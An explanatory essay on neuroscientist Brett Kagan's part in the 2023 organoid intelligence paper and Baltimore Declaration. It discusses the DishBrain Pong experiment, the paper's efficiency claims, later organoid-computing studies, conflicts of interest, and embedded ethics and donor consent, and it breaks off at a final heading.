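# Brett Kagan's part in the 2023 organoid intelligence paper and the Baltimore Declaration

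## What are the organoid intelligence paper and the Baltimore Declaration, and what did Kagan contribute?

Organoid intelligence (OI) is a proposed field of research that would use brain organoids, small three-dimensional cultures of human brain cells, to store and process information. Two texts published in the journal *Frontiers in Science* on 28 February 2023 launched the field. *Organoid intelligence (OI)* ("the paper"), by Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues (2023), sets out a research programme. *The Baltimore declaration toward the exploration of organoid intelligence* ("the Declaration"), by Hartung, Smirnova, Morales Pantoja and colleagues (2023), is a public appeal of about 400 words.

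Brett Kagan is an author of both the organoid intelligence (OI) paper and the Baltimore Declaration. Kagan is chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, a Melbourne start-up that connects living neurons to computer chips, and has a PhD in neuroscience focused on stem cell therapy, according to the Foresight Institute's short profile *Brett J. Kagan*. Kagan's link to OI is DishBrain, a system in which neurons in a dish improved at a simplified version of the video game Pong, as Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues reported in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022).

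### Stem cells, organoids and electrodes

The research described in both texts relies on induced pluripotent stem cells. To make them, researchers take mature cells, typically from a skin sample, and reprogram them to behave like the cells of an early embryo, which can turn into almost any tissue. Because this method doesn't use embryos, Smirnova and colleagues call it less ethically problematic than starting from embryonic stem cells. But the resulting tissue carries the donor's genome, so the rights of cell donors come up in both texts.

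Laboratories can turn such stem cells into neurons and grow them as a monolayer culture, a single sheet of cells on the bottom of a dish. A monolayer is easy to feed and to connect to electronics, but it has little of a brain's structure. A brain organoid can start from the same stem cells but grows in three dimensions. Its cells clump together and organize themselves into some of the cell types and layers of a developing brain.

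The organoids from the Johns Hopkins laboratory behind the paper measure less than half a millimetre across and hold fewer than 100,000 cells. Each is about one three-millionth the size of a human brain. Other groups have grown organoids of three to five millimetres and kept some cultures for more than a year. Most of these organoids fire electrical signals spontaneously. About 40% of the nerve fibres in the Hopkins organoids have a coat of myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds signals, compared with roughly half in a human brain. Smirnova and colleagues concede that the anatomy of organoids is unpredictable.

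They also contain glia, the cells that support neurons. Miller (2023) recalls in *Organoid intelligence*, a commentary published alongside the paper, that laboratories long avoided such mixtures. They preferred populations descended from a single cell because these stayed consistent over time, and they often regarded other cells as contaminants.

Researchers exchange signals with a culture through a microelectrode array, a chip with a grid of tiny electrodes. Neurons signal by brief changes in voltage. An electrode close to a neuron can detect these changes and can also deliver a small pulse that makes the neuron fire, so a computer can both read from the cells and write to them. A flat chip suits a monolayer because the whole sheet lies on the electrodes, but only the underside of an organoid touches the chip. David Gracias, a Johns Hopkins engineer, raised this problem at the project's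 first workshop and presented one solution, an array that folds around the organoid like a miniature version of the electrode cap that records brain waves from the scalp. *First Organoid Intelligence (OI) workshop to form an OI community* (Morales Pantoja, Smirnova and colleagues, 2023) describes his presentation.

The two OI texts cited Kagan for the result of his Pong experiment, which used monolayers on a flat array, not organoids. Some of the monolayers came from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells.

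### From the workshop to publication

The idea came from Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. Thomas Hartung, a toxicologist who directs the university's Center for Alternatives to Animal Testing, told the workshop that the team there had been developing OI for two years along four tracks: ethics, organoids, electrophysiology and data analysis. The workshop took place online on 22–24 February 2022. It opened with a day of talks, continued with working groups on the four tracks, and closed with reports and plans.

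The organisers knew before the workshop what they wanted from it. The programme, Johns Hopkins University's *First Organoid Intelligence Workshop* (2022), describes a meeting "geared toward a consensus paper and a call on the scientific community", and the Declaration was on the agenda for the last working session. Participants had also received an early draft of the paper before they met. This doesn't quite fit the paper's own history of the project, in which the Declaration's vision "led to the development of the program", because some version of that program was already in circulation before the meeting.

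Accounts of the funding differ slightly. The Declaration and the paper list the university's Whiting School of Engineering and the publisher, Frontiers, among the funders. Morales Pantoja and colleagues list those two as co-hosts and say the money came from the Doerenkamp-Zbinden Foundation through a toxicology think tank. The foundation, which is Swiss, also endows Hartung's chair. Frontiers' chief executive editor, Fred Fenter, opened the workshop and announced that the paper would be an inaugural article of the company's new flagship journal, with plain-language summaries and a children's version planned for the journal's articles. The journal formally received the paper almost six months later.

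A third text, the workshop report, came out the same day as the other two in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, where Hartung was chief editor.

| Text | Authors | Received | Accepted | Editor and reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper | 21 | 11 August 2022 | 7 February 2023 | Arti Ahluwalia (editor); Karl Friston and Gary Miller |
| The Declaration | 43 | 12 October 2022 | 23 November 2022 | The journal's editorial office; no outside reviewer named |
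| The workshop report | 42 | 5 December 2022 | 8 February 2023 | Huixiao Hong (editor); Hui Liu and Jonathan Andrew Miller |

A University of Nottingham blog post describes researchers signing the Declaration as part of the workshop. Participants did agree on a declaration, according to the workshop report, but the journal received the published version almost eight months later. The people named on that version are authors who approved the text, not signatories.

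### What the Declaration argues

The Declaration has six paragraphs. In the first, the workshop's participants call on scientists everywhere to explore how cultures of human brain cells could help us understand the brain and develop "new forms of biocomputing", and to address the ethical implications as they go. They then explain that "organoid intelligence" is meant to parallel "artificial intelligence", which they define as enabling computers to do tasks that normally require human intelligence.

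The authors write that OI could explain how memory and learning work in human tissue. It could also lead to biological computers, or hybrids of cells and silicon, that avoid some limits of present machines. They expect better interfaces between brains and machines, and new ways to model and treat dementia and other degenerative diseases. They hedge these claims with "could" and "holds promise", but call the opportunities "game-changing" and the potential "world-changing".

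The fourth paragraph lists what OI still needed in early 2023, which, taken at face value, was nearly every component. Stem cell science and bioengineering would have to recreate brain architectures and model what the authors carefully call "pseudo-cognitive capabilities". To model learning through feedback, engineers would need ways to deliver signals to an organoid, measure its response and feed the consequences back to it. New machine learning and data methods would then be needed to interpret the recordings.

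The authors then describe the ethical challenges as significant and "largely unexplored", such as possible consciousness in organoids and the interests of cell donors. They ask for continuing discussion that involves all stakeholders, takes public values into account and leads to an accepted ethical framework. They set no limit on any experiment and don't say who should write the framework or by when. The last paragraph invites other scientists to join.

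The Baltimore Declaration offers little argument and lists "manifesto" as its first keyword. It contains no data, and its only reference is to the organoid intelligence paper, which supplies the definition of OI and the case that breakthroughs are necessary. Readers who want evidence for the Declaration's promises have to look in the paper, which the journal accepted eleven weeks after the Declaration.

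### Kagan's part

Kagan is the only author from Cortical Labs on either text. The Declaration states that Hartung, Lena Smirnova and Itzy Morales Pantoja, all of the Center for Alternatives to Animal Testing, drafted it, and that all the authors reviewed and approved the final version. Kagan is therefore a coauthor who endorsed the Declaration but did not write or initiate it.

Kagan's contribution to the paper is harder to identify. Its contribution note credits all 21 authors with a "substantial, direct, and intellectual contribution". Kagan is listed twelfth, but the order doesn't show what he contributed, because the names after the first seven are almost alphabetical until Hartung, the corresponding author, who comes last. Kagan may have supplied the passages on training cells through feedback, but other coauthors also had relevant experience. Alysson Muotri's laboratory at the University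 of California, San Diego, had already used the electrical activity of organoids to steer a walking robot. Without drafts or testimony, no passage can safely be attributed to Kagan.

Kagan was not among the speakers or discussion group leaders listed in Johns Hopkins University's workshop programme, and the published report does not summarise any talk by Kagan. Hartung described the Pong experiment to the audience as a proof of concept by colleagues at Cortical Labs who were also taking part. Kagan is one of the report's 42 authors, all of whom contributed to the workshop discussions and the writing, according to Morales Pantoja and colleagues, who also thank a second attendee from the company, Brad Watmuff. Kagan most likely joined in from the floor or in a working group.

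There is also no good reason to credit Kagan with naming the field. The paper's statement "We have coined the term" formally includes Kagan, who is one of its 21 authors. But the workshop report credits Smirnova and Hartung with developing the project, and *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces*, a 2025 review, attributes the term to Hartung and colleagues. Kagan and the other DishBrain researchers coined "synthetic biological intelligence", which they apply to goal-directed behaviour in engineered cultures of neurons, including flat ones. In the paper, Smirnova and colleagues treat that as an earlier, separate term.

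Kagan's demonstrable contributions were the experiment, which the paper's authors call "the only study resembling our vision", and a company willing to take it further. In *Real AI will need biology*, Science in Public's press release for the paper, Kagan says that Cortical Labs "is now trying to replicate that work with brain organoids", and presents the collaboration as a point of contact for industry. Kagan also describes the team as "assembled by Professor Hartung and colleagues", which agrees with the contribution notes about who led. The release's opening is less careful. It attributes the proposal to researchers from Johns Hopkins "together with" Kagan, and leaves out Muotri and Jens Schwamborn of the University of Luxembourg, the other two authors from outside Johns Hopkins. Someone who read only the release could easily take Kagan for a joint leader of the project.

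### Declared interests and peer review

Kagan had a financial interest in the field. Both texts disclose his employment by Cortical Labs, his shares in the company and patents on related technology. The paper also states that nobody received funding or other incentives for taking part in the publication.

Several coauthors had comparable interests. Hartung is an inventor on a Johns Hopkins patent for producing brain organoids and receives a share of the royalties from AxoSim, the New Orleans company that licenses it. He and Smirnova both consult for AxoSim, and two other Declaration authors were AxoSim employees. Muotri co-founded and part-owns TISMOO, which works on genetic analysis and organoids, with autism among its targets. Schwamborn is an inventor on a patent for midbrain organoids and co-founded OrganoTherapeutics, which holds the licence. Such ties are common in biotechnology, and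 the authors disclosed them. They still bear on how to read the Declaration, because it urges laboratories to take up brain organoids in large numbers, and two of its three drafters had links to a company that could profit if they did.

A more specific difficulty is that one of the paper's two reviewers, Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, is also the last-named author of the DishBrain study. He therefore assessed a manuscript that presented his own experiment as the one real precedent for the proposal and had a DishBrain colleague, Kagan, among its authors. The collaboration was current, since *Neuron* published the DishBrain study in December 2022, while the OI paper was under review. The paper's conflict-of-interest statement covers the authors' interests and does not mention the connection.

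How much this matters depends on the claim. Few people know both neural cultures and the theory behind the Pong experiment, so some overlap was hard to avoid. The paper is also partly critical, saying that monolayers like Kagan's "poorly replicate the complexity" of a living brain. The other reviewer, Gary Miller of Columbia University, had no part in DishBrain but wrote the approving commentary quoted above, which the journal accepted the day before it accepted the paper. The paper's peer review is therefore weak independent support for the standing of Kagan's experiment in particular.

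There is no sign that the Declaration had outside review. The journal's editorial office approved it. The journal could send editorials to outside reviewers, since *Brain organoids* (Quirion, 2023), an editorial on the organoid intelligence paper, has a named academic reviewer, Ahluwalia. A manifesto perhaps doesn't need peer review, but this one should not be cited as a peer-reviewed finding.

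## What did the paper propose to build, and how far did Kagan's experiment support it?

In *Organoid intelligence (OI)*, Smirnova and colleagues describe a biological computer made of brain organoids that learn from feedback. They planned to grow larger organoids, keep them alive, surround them with electrodes, train them, and then connect them to one another and to sensors. By early 2023, laboratories had begun growing larger organoids and recording from them. The one close precedent for the training was Kagan's Pong experiment, which used flat cultures rather than organoids.

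### The plan, from larger organoids to networks

The Johns Hopkins organoids hold fewer than 100,000 cells, and the team wanted about 10 million. At the same density, an organoid with a hundred times as many cells would be roughly 2.3 millimetres wide instead of half a millimetre. Most organoids have no blood vessels, so nutrients reach only about 0.3 millimetres in, and cells deeper than that starve. Every cell in a half-millimetre organoid is close enough to the surface to be fed, but about 40% of the tissue in the larger one would be too deep.

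Smirnova and colleagues therefore proposed microfluidic perfusion, in which very fine channels would bring in oxygen and nutrients and carry away waste, as blood vessels do. The channels could also release neurotransmitters, the chemicals that neurons use to signal, at chosen spots, so that researchers could send an organoid chemical as well as electrical messages. The New York Times (2025) has since described clusters of up to two million cells, a fifth of the target, in Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard. The oldest of these clusters is seven years old.

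The team would read from and write to the organoids with the folding electrode shells that Gracias had presented at the workshop. In the paper's example, a shell around a half-millimetre organoid picked up spontaneous activity on three channels. A shell touches only the surface, so the authors also considered growing organoids around Neuropixels, needle-like silicon probes that neuroscientists use in mice and rats. They estimated that one probe would take up about 1.5% of a one-millimetre organoid and come within range of about 14% of its cells. The authors thought such limited coverage might not matter much, since cochlear implants convey useful sound with only 10 to 22 electrodes.

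They set a modest standard for learning, which an organoid meets if it comes to give a particular response to a particular pattern of stimulation more often, and retains that change. They are less consistent about how to teach it. In one passage they plan supervised learning, in which a trainer specifies the right response. In another they write that the usual supervised methods, which correct each connection in a network according to its share of the error, could not be carried out in an organoid. In that passage they lean towards reinforcement learning, in which the system only gets feedback on how well it did. The second passage is more convincing and closer to what Kagan did.

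The team also wanted a molecular check. Neurons switch on "immediate early genes" when they process information and form memories. The team aimed for growth conditions in which 10–30% of an organoid's neurons switch on these genes in response to a signal, as in the parts of the brain that learn. If nearly all of them did, the cause might be something more like a seizure.

Under the paper's plan, researchers would first join two brain organoids, one receiving input and the other producing output, then add a retinal organoid as a primitive eye, and finally connect many organoids in networks with sensors and machines. The authors admitted that they were "still quite far away" from being able to change the connections between retinal and brain tissue in a controlled way.

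A medical use would require much less of the technology. Hartung told Fierce Biotech, in *Neuron, meet silicon*, that researchers could compare healthy organoids with ones grown from the cells of an Alzheimer's patient, and look for substances that restore the quality of learning. The organoids would only have to learn measurably and repeatably, even if they learned badly. Hartung added that there was already "pretty good evidence", from DishBrain, that such a system can learn.

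### How the neurons played Pong

For most of their cultures, Kagan and colleagues placed roughly a million cells on a chip, about ten times as many as a Hopkins organoid contains. The chip had about 26,000 electrodes in an area of eight square millimetres and could record from 1,024 of them at once.

Eight electrodes in a "sensory" region conveyed the ball's position. The choice of electrode indicated where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate rose from 4 a second when the ball was at the far wall to 40 when it was at the paddle's wall. Every 10 milliseconds the software counted the signals from two "motor" regions. More activity in one moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down. The researchers scaled the two counts to compensate for cultures in which one region was more active than the other, but they used no machine learning to interpret them, so any learning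 had to happen in the cells.

When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of pulses at random places and times, at twice the voltage, and then a pause before the ball set off in a random direction. The design comes from the free energy principle, a theory associated with Friston which holds that living systems act to make their sensory input more predictable. If the theory is right, neurons should shift towards activity that avoids the random pulses, which here means hitting the ball, even though neither signal is a reward in the ordinary sense.

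Sessions lasted 20 minutes, and the researchers compared the first five minutes with the last fifteen. They analysed 101 sessions with 9 mouse cultures and 138 with 11 human ones. The controls were chips with no cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no signals, and a simulated paddle driven by random noise. Average rally length rose significantly only in the cultures that both moved the paddle and received signals. The t-statistic, which compares a change with its statistical uncertainty, was 6.15 for the mouse cultures and 10.44 for the human ones. If rally length had not really changed, differences that large would occur less than once in ten million tries.

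A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Cultures that received the predictable and random signals improved during a session. Cultures that got silence instead did not improve significantly, though they ended up ahead of cultures in a game that never reacted to a miss. Cultures in that game still received the ball's position throughout. This is the best evidence in the study that the feedback, rather than stimulation alone, produced the learning.

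The improvement was real but limited. The human cultures began below the controls, so part of their gain was catching up, but they finished with longer average rallies than every control group. On rallies of more than three hits, they finished ahead of the simulated paddle but not significantly ahead of the empty chips. The very small p-value for the human cultures appears to have been calculated as if all 138 sessions were independent, although they came from 11 cultures. The researchers did not randomise the experiments and hid the conditions from the analysts only where possible.

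The cultures also didn't reliably carry their learning over from one session to the next. They "appeared to relearn associations with each new session", which Kagan and colleagues put down to the type of cell, since cortical neurons do not specialise in long-term memory. (The study's title calls this behaviour "sentience", a word that started a dispute of its own.)

### What a flat culture leaves open

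DishBrain was the closest precedent because it had the feedback loop that the training step of the OI plan needs. Living neurons, some of them human, received signals and acted on a simulated world, and the results came back to them within milliseconds. In earlier experiments, cultured rat neurons had learned to separate mixed signals, but their responses didn't affect the signals they received next. Smirnova and colleagues knew of no study that had used brain organoids as learning systems.

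DishBrain doesn't show that organoids can do the same. Its researchers could assign one patch of cells to input and others to output, which is harder in an organoid because its anatomy is unpredictable and most of its neurons are out of the electrodes' reach. Layout mattered even in DishBrain's flat cultures. Those with activity too uneven between the two motor regions did no better than the controls. It is reasonable to suppose that organoids might still learn better, since they have denser tissue, more realistic structure and myelin, but an experiment on flat cultures can't test this.

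Useful computing is even further off. Beating a random paddle shows that the neurons adapted, but a few lines of ordinary code can play simplified Pong without missing. A computer also has to keep what it learns, and storing information is half of what OI is supposed to do. In pilot tests, the cells did not even tolerate sessions longer than an hour and a half.

### The ten-billion-fold efficiency claim

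The case for going to all this trouble rests largely on efficiency. Smirnova and colleagues write that a machine needs 10¹⁰ (ten billion) times as much energy as a person to learn a new task. They don't show the multiplication, but their figures allow a reconstruction. The energy spent on learning is power multiplied by the time per example and the number of examples:

- **Power:** a computing cluster uses about 10⁶ watts and an adult about 100, a ratio of 10⁴.
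- **Examples:** people learn to tell "same" from "different" after about 10 examples, while 10⁷ were not enough for a machine in 2018, a ratio of at least 10⁶.
- **Time per example:** the authors assume it is equal.

Together these give 10⁴ × 10⁶ = 10¹⁰. The paper also compares the 21-megawatt supercomputer Frontier with the brain's 20 watts, which gives a larger power ratio of 10⁶. Using that ratio would give 10¹², so the published figure probably uses the whole body's 100 watts.

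The figure of ten billion depends heavily on the assumption of equal time, because machines get through examples far faster than people. The paper's own example gives a far smaller ratio. Training AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at the board game Go, took about 4 × 10¹⁰ joules, which the paper equates with a decade of an active adult's metabolism. A player who needs ten years to master Go therefore uses about as much energy as AlphaGo did. If we count only the 20 watts the player's brain uses during five hours of practice a day, AlphaGo used about 30 times as much.

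Another problem with extrapolating from people to organoids is that a person who learns from ten examples draws on an evolved brain and years of experience, which an organoid lacks. The authors partly acknowledge this. They call the comparisons illustrations and note that OI's power demands would be very different from the body's because cell culture uses so much energy.

Power measurements now exist for one such machine, the CL1, which Cortical Labs sells and which combines a chip, living neurons and the equipment that keeps them alive. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute, reports a median draw of 22.7 watts across 67 units logged over two days. That is slightly more than an entire human brain uses, though the cultures in the study's experiments started with at most about 200,000 neurons. The researchers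 note that a workstation with a graphics processor uses around 600 watts, but that nobody yet knows how much computing the CL1's neurons do for the power it draws.

The 2023 remarks on the limits of AI are out of date. Smirnova and colleagues wrote that energy consumption prevented AI from matching people at complex tasks such as driving. By 2025 Waymo was running a paid driverless taxi service in several US cities.

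### Experiments since the paper

Organoid research has advanced on several of the steps. In 2023 Cai and colleagues used organoids for speech recognition in a system called Brainoware, which *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces* describes as a milestone. Brainoware uses reservoir computing, in which the tissue transforms incoming signals in complicated ways and an ordinary program learns to interpret the result, so the organoid can be useful without learning the task.

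In 2025 the Johns Hopkins group, with Kagan as a coauthor, published a study of learning-related plasticity in human organoids in *Communications Biology*. Alam El Din and colleagues concluded that the organoids have the building blocks for basic learning and memory, such as connections that change in strength after stimulation. This supports the biological part of the 2023 plan, but organoids with these building blocks are still some way short of learning a task. The group is also pursuing the nearer goal of using organoids to help identify substances that damage learning and memory. Mohapatra, Alam El Din and colleagues (2026), in *Towards learning and memory risk assessment with human brain organoids*, review how this could work.

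Robbins and colleagues came closest to repeating DishBrain in three dimensions when they trained organoids grown from mouse cells. The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes the result as goal-directed learning on a control task. *Organoid Brain-Machine-Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair* identifies the task as Cartpole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart in a simulation. So some organoids can improve through feedback, which nobody had shown when the OI paper came out, but this result doesn't establish whether human organoids can.

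Researchers have also tried parts of the last step, linking organoids to each other and to sensors. Osaki and colleagues let two human organoids grow bundles of nerve fibres into each other, and the pair developed more complex activity than single organoids. In the 2025 study *Non-genetic neuromodulation with graphene optoelectronic actuators*, a walking robot's sensor triggered light stimulation of a brain organoid whenever an obstacle came within about 25 centimetres.

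In 2026 another team converted the output of touch sensors moving over Braille into electrical pulses, delivered them to organoids and classified the responses. The experiment was open-loop, meaning the tissue received no feedback. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* presents it as a study of encoding and decoding, not "a direct test of organoid learning". Headlines about organoids that read Braille are therefore exaggerated.

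Cortical Labs' own results still come from flat cultures, or monolayers. Zhou and colleagues had 26 of them steer through a six-by-six grid towards simulated food, guided by a signal for the direction of its smell. They tried 1,296 stimulation settings over about 4,000 hours and found 12 that consistently produced learning. Among the best tenth of settings in one experiment, the share of correct moves rose from 35% in the first round to 42% in the fifth, compared with 33% by chance. Chips without cells stayed near 10%. Selecting the best settings by their scores inflates these figures somewhat, but the researchers also reproduced the learning in different cultures.

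The neurons scored about 1.2 times as high as a small artificial network that had the same number of moves to learn from. The network needed at least four times as many rounds to catch up. This somewhat supports the claim that neurons learn from fewer examples, though a factor of four is far smaller than a million. Each move also took the neurons several seconds, while a computer can run extra rounds almost instantly.

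Cortical Labs' best-known demonstration, from 2026, is a CL1 playing the shooting game Doom. The company says the CL1's neurons "grow across a silicon chip", so this too was a flat culture. The project's documentation, *neural interface*, describes software that turns the state of the game into stimulation through 59 usable electrodes and turns the neurons' signals back into movements. A video can't show how much of the play comes from the cells rather than the software. Controls like those in the Pong study would be needed to measure that.

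Envisioning's newsletter *Neither Artificial Nor Intelligent (132)* reported that the cells learned a simplified Doom in a week, compared with 18 months for Pong. The comparison is misleading as a measure of learning speed because the Pong cultures improved within minutes, so the 18 months must mostly reflect the time people spent developing the system. The demonstration does show that the equipment has become much easier to use.

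Outside reviewers are still cautious about both kinds of culture. *Neuromorphic Devices and Computing for Sensing, Memory, and Control*, an August 2026 review, lists measurable learning, consistent cultures and reproducible findings among the goals the field has yet to meet.

### Does Kagan still favour organoids?

When the organoid intelligence paper came out, Kagan said that Cortical Labs was trying to repeat the Pong result with organoids. His later work treats them as one option among several. *Starting a Synthetic Biological Intelligence Lab from Scratch* (2024), a tutorial he coauthored, classes organoid intelligence as a subset of synthetic biological intelligence, his own broader term. It also describes organoids as widely believed to reproduce the brain's structure and function better than traditional cultures. Kagan discussed the choice between these options again in a 2025 *Cell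 Biomaterials* article, "Two roads diverged".

Kagan's position is clearest in a 2025 review, *Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro*. He, Habibollahi and colleagues expect future work to focus on patterned monolayers, organoids "or some combination of both". In a patterned monolayer, engineers use chemical coatings or tiny walls to control where the neurons grow, which gives a flat culture some designed structure. The review therefore favours more structured cultures than the unpatterned sheets used in the Pong experiment, but it doesn't rank organoids above patterned monolayers.

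In the same review, Kagan and his coauthors set out to find the "minimal viable brain", the smallest set of neuron types that can perform a given kind of information processing. They expect different functions to need different sets. The OI paper proposes starting from tissue that organises itself and making it bigger and more brain-like. Kagan now seems more interested in working out which parts are necessary and building from those, whether or not the result is an organoid.

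## What did the authors mean by embedded ethics, and is it enough?

Embedded ethics means that ethicists work inside a research team throughout a project and feed their analysis back into the work. In *Organoid intelligence (OI)*, Smirnova and colleagues chose this method to handle the moral questions that larger, trained organoids would raise. It is a good way to notice problems early, but it isn't enough on its own, because the paper gives the ethicists no power to stop an experiment and doesn't specify when one should be stopped.

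### What worried the authors

A brain organoid's small size and young age can make it seem more harmless than it is. At 12 weeks, a human fetus has about three billion cells in the part of the brain that becomes the neocortex, at least 30,000 times as many as a whole Johns Hopkins organoid and 300 times as many as the planned organoids of 10 million cells would have. But growth factors speed up the organoids' development, so at 10 weeks they already show myelin, which a fetus starts to form only after 20 weeks. The authors add that long training might change organoids further and perhaps increase their cognitive abilities.

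Smirnova and colleagues ask whether organoids could feel pain and, if so, whether they would suffer, "even in rudimentary ways". They expect the worry to grow as organoids gain inputs, outputs and a primitive memory. They concede that nobody can check an organoid for consciousness until scientists agree on the criteria. One candidate test, the perturbational complexity index, scores how complex a brain's response to a pulse is. They doubt it would settle the matter, since bare responsiveness to stimuli (their meaning of "sentience") might explain the same behaviour. They stress that the programme doesn't aim to recreate human consciousness, but this is only partly reassuring, because an organoid could become conscious without anyone intending it, and its suffering wouldn't have to resemble a person's.

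The paper predicts that researchers will face the Greely Dilemma, named after Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who described it in 2021. Scientists study models of the human brain because many experiments on living people would be wrong. As a model becomes more faithful, it becomes more useful, but it also raises more of the concerns that led scientists to use a model. The dilemma is sharper for OI than for most organoid research. A laboratory that studies one disease may only need tissue that reproduces that disease, whereas a biological computer has to learn and remember, and many people connect those abilities with moral status. Kagan's later search for a "minimal viable brain" might offer a solution if the parts needed for computing differ from the parts needed for feeling, but nobody yet knows whether they do.

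Some objections don't depend on what an organoid can feel. Smirnova and colleagues expect many people to care more about what makes something human than about its cognitive abilities, and to see human-like creations in a laboratory as an affront to human dignity. Lavazza and Reichlin (2023) raise a related worry, using a comparison with artificial wombs. They argue that reproducing the body's processes by technical means can encourage people to treat human life as something to manipulate and use.

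The paper's remaining concerns are intellectual property and the interests of the people whose cells become organoids. Its Box 1 offers a "preliminary framework" of ethical considerations, which the authors based on discussions at the 2022 workshop. Morales Pantoja and colleagues list the questions that came out of the workshop's ethics track:

- Could brain organoids become conscious or sentient, and what is consciousness?
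- Could they feel pain or suffer, and from which stage of development?
- Must researchers tell a donor if they discover something relevant to the donor's health?
- Do donors have rights over new uses that their consent form didn't mention?
- What are the technical, ethical and legal boundaries for OI?

The running text of the paper's ethics section covers the first four in some form, but it never returns to the boundaries.

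### How the method is supposed to work

Under the paper's proposal, an ethics team joins the scientists to identify, discuss and analyse problems as they arise. The scientists take the analysis into account in the next round of research, and the process repeats. The authors call this a standard approach and cite a 2020 article by McLennan and colleagues, who proposed it for the development of AI. The workshop report gives more practical detail, recommending ethicists in every OI grant or research team and a questionnaire about possible harmful consequences. Two of the paper's 21 authors, Jeffrey Kahn and Lomax Boyd, came from Johns Hopkins' own bioethics institute, so ethicists and scientists were to some extent already working together.

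The main argument for this arrangement is that it raises ethical questions early enough to shape the research. A University of Nottingham blog post describes it as making ethics part of the research process instead of an afterthought. In the Pong experiment, for example, an ethicist present at the design stage could have asked whether the random pulses after each miss could be gentler, though there is no evidence that the neurons felt anything. Cultures that got silence instead didn't learn reliably, so gentler pulses might also have made learning less reliable. The team could have weighed that risk before building a series of experiments on one kind of feedback.

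Smirnova and colleagues acknowledge that embedded ethics has "no inherent mechanisms" for finding out what the public values or bringing those values into the work. The paper's opening summary gives a different impression, because it includes members of the public in the embedded teams. Smirnova and colleagues propose a three-way feedback loop in which researchers describe a specific application, ethicists analyse it using theoretical principles, and members of the public with differing moral views evaluate it. Those views then go back to the researchers and ethicists. They want the public side to include people whom OI could especially affect, such as neurodiversity advocates, which is sensible for a programme that plans to study autism with organoids.

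The authors only sketch this loop. They don't explain who would choose the members of the public, or what would happen if those people rejected an application. They also recommend public engagement partly because it will "prevent adverse public reactions" and increase the field's impact. That motive fits badly with a real consultation, which has to accept "don't do this" as an answer.

### A donor whose cells go into a computer

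Suppose a woman gives a skin sample for dementia research and signs a broad consent form for stem cell studies. Ten years later, a laboratory wants to grow organoids from her cells and train them for computing. An embedded ethicist would probably notice that the new purpose has little to do with the old one. The ethicist might also ask what the laboratory should do if her organoids learned unusually badly, since that could indicate disease or just a poor batch of cells.

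At the workshop, the Johns Hopkins bioethicist Debra Mathews presented some evidence of what donors might want, drawn from interviews with 60 people, most of them patients with conditions such as cystic fibrosis or eye disease. They broadly supported organoid research but were more cautious about brain organoids and wanted limits on questionable uses. The researchers recommended asking donors for consent again as research develops, particularly those who gave their cells as children. About two-thirds of the interviewees had a college or graduate degree, so their views may not be typical.

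Another team, whose proposals Drug Target Review summarised, recommended consent for each specific project. Researchers would tell donors that their cells will become brain organoids and that the organoids' potential for consciousness is uncertain, and would explain what precautions the project is taking. But participants at a November 2025 conference on brain organoids at Asilomar, California, warned that requiring specific consent for every possible use could become unworkable. They also recognised that some donors might object specifically to computing, because they see it as creating artificial life or human–machine hybrids. *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, the conference report, records no consensus on the best form of consent.

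Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues, including the philosopher Julian Savulescu, also discuss this problem in *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2023), where they call informed consent "particularly challenging" for synthetic biological intelligence (SBI). They want donors to understand the specific implications, have time to reflect and be able to negotiate fair terms. But they also argue that these requirements shouldn't hold up research, especially early on, because giving skin, saliva or a little blood is easy and a few donors can supply many systems.

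This argument supports strict consent better than relaxed consent. If willing donors are easy to find, a laboratory can limit itself to cells from people who have agreed to their use in computing. In the example, it should ask the woman again and choose another donor if she refuses or can't be reached. Relying on a few donors is a drawback in drug testing, as Kagan and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the article. Most existing stem cell lines come from people of European ancestry, and results from those lines may not hold for other people.

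An embedded ethicist could recommend contacting the woman. But Smirnova and colleagues don't describe what happens if the laboratory disagrees.

### No threshold and no veto

The OI paper's ethics section names no size, behaviour or pattern of brain activity at which researchers should pause. It gives the ethics team no veto and no outside body to appeal to. Ordinary research rules still apply, but they require little for this kind of work. According to the Asilomar Conference report, the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research only require scientists to report work on organoids in a dish, and don't require a review, however complex the organoid.

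Morales Pantoja and colleagues had gone further in their workshop report, calling for "clear demarcations" between research that is allowed and research that scientists should not pursue. Kagan, Hartung and Smirnova put their names to both texts. Koplin and Savulescu had already outlined a moral framework in *Moral limits of brain organoid research* (2019), which they intended to address possible consciousness without unduly impeding research. Smirnova and colleagues cite it, but object that nobody knows whether such frameworks satisfy the public's moral concerns. That is a fair reason to consult the public, but it doesn't explain why the field should have no provisional limits.

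The best defence of the omission is that any threshold would have been arbitrary in 2023, since scientists had no agreed test for consciousness. This is a convincing argument against a permanent ban above some number of neurons, but much less so against a trigger for review, which only has to determine when someone outside the team examines the work. An overly cautious trigger would mainly lead to some paperwork and delay.

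Independence is also a problem, because embedded ethicists depend on the team for information and may depend on it for funding and publications. That makes it harder to tell colleagues to stop, especially when some of them hold shares or patents in the technology, as Kagan and several coauthors did. Nothing suggests that Kahn or Boyd softened their advice. An outside committee would have more freedom to object, but it usually sees a project after the main decisions and knows less about the details, so OI needs both kinds of oversight.

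Three of the OI authors, Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova, wrote more about oversight in *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* (2024). They call for stringent oversight of experiments that put human organoids into animals. They also report an argument that using lab-grown human cells to improve a machine isn't wrong in itself, but they consider it significant that users of a device containing human brain tissue would probably feel moral discomfort.

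### Should scientists prevent consciousness or study it?

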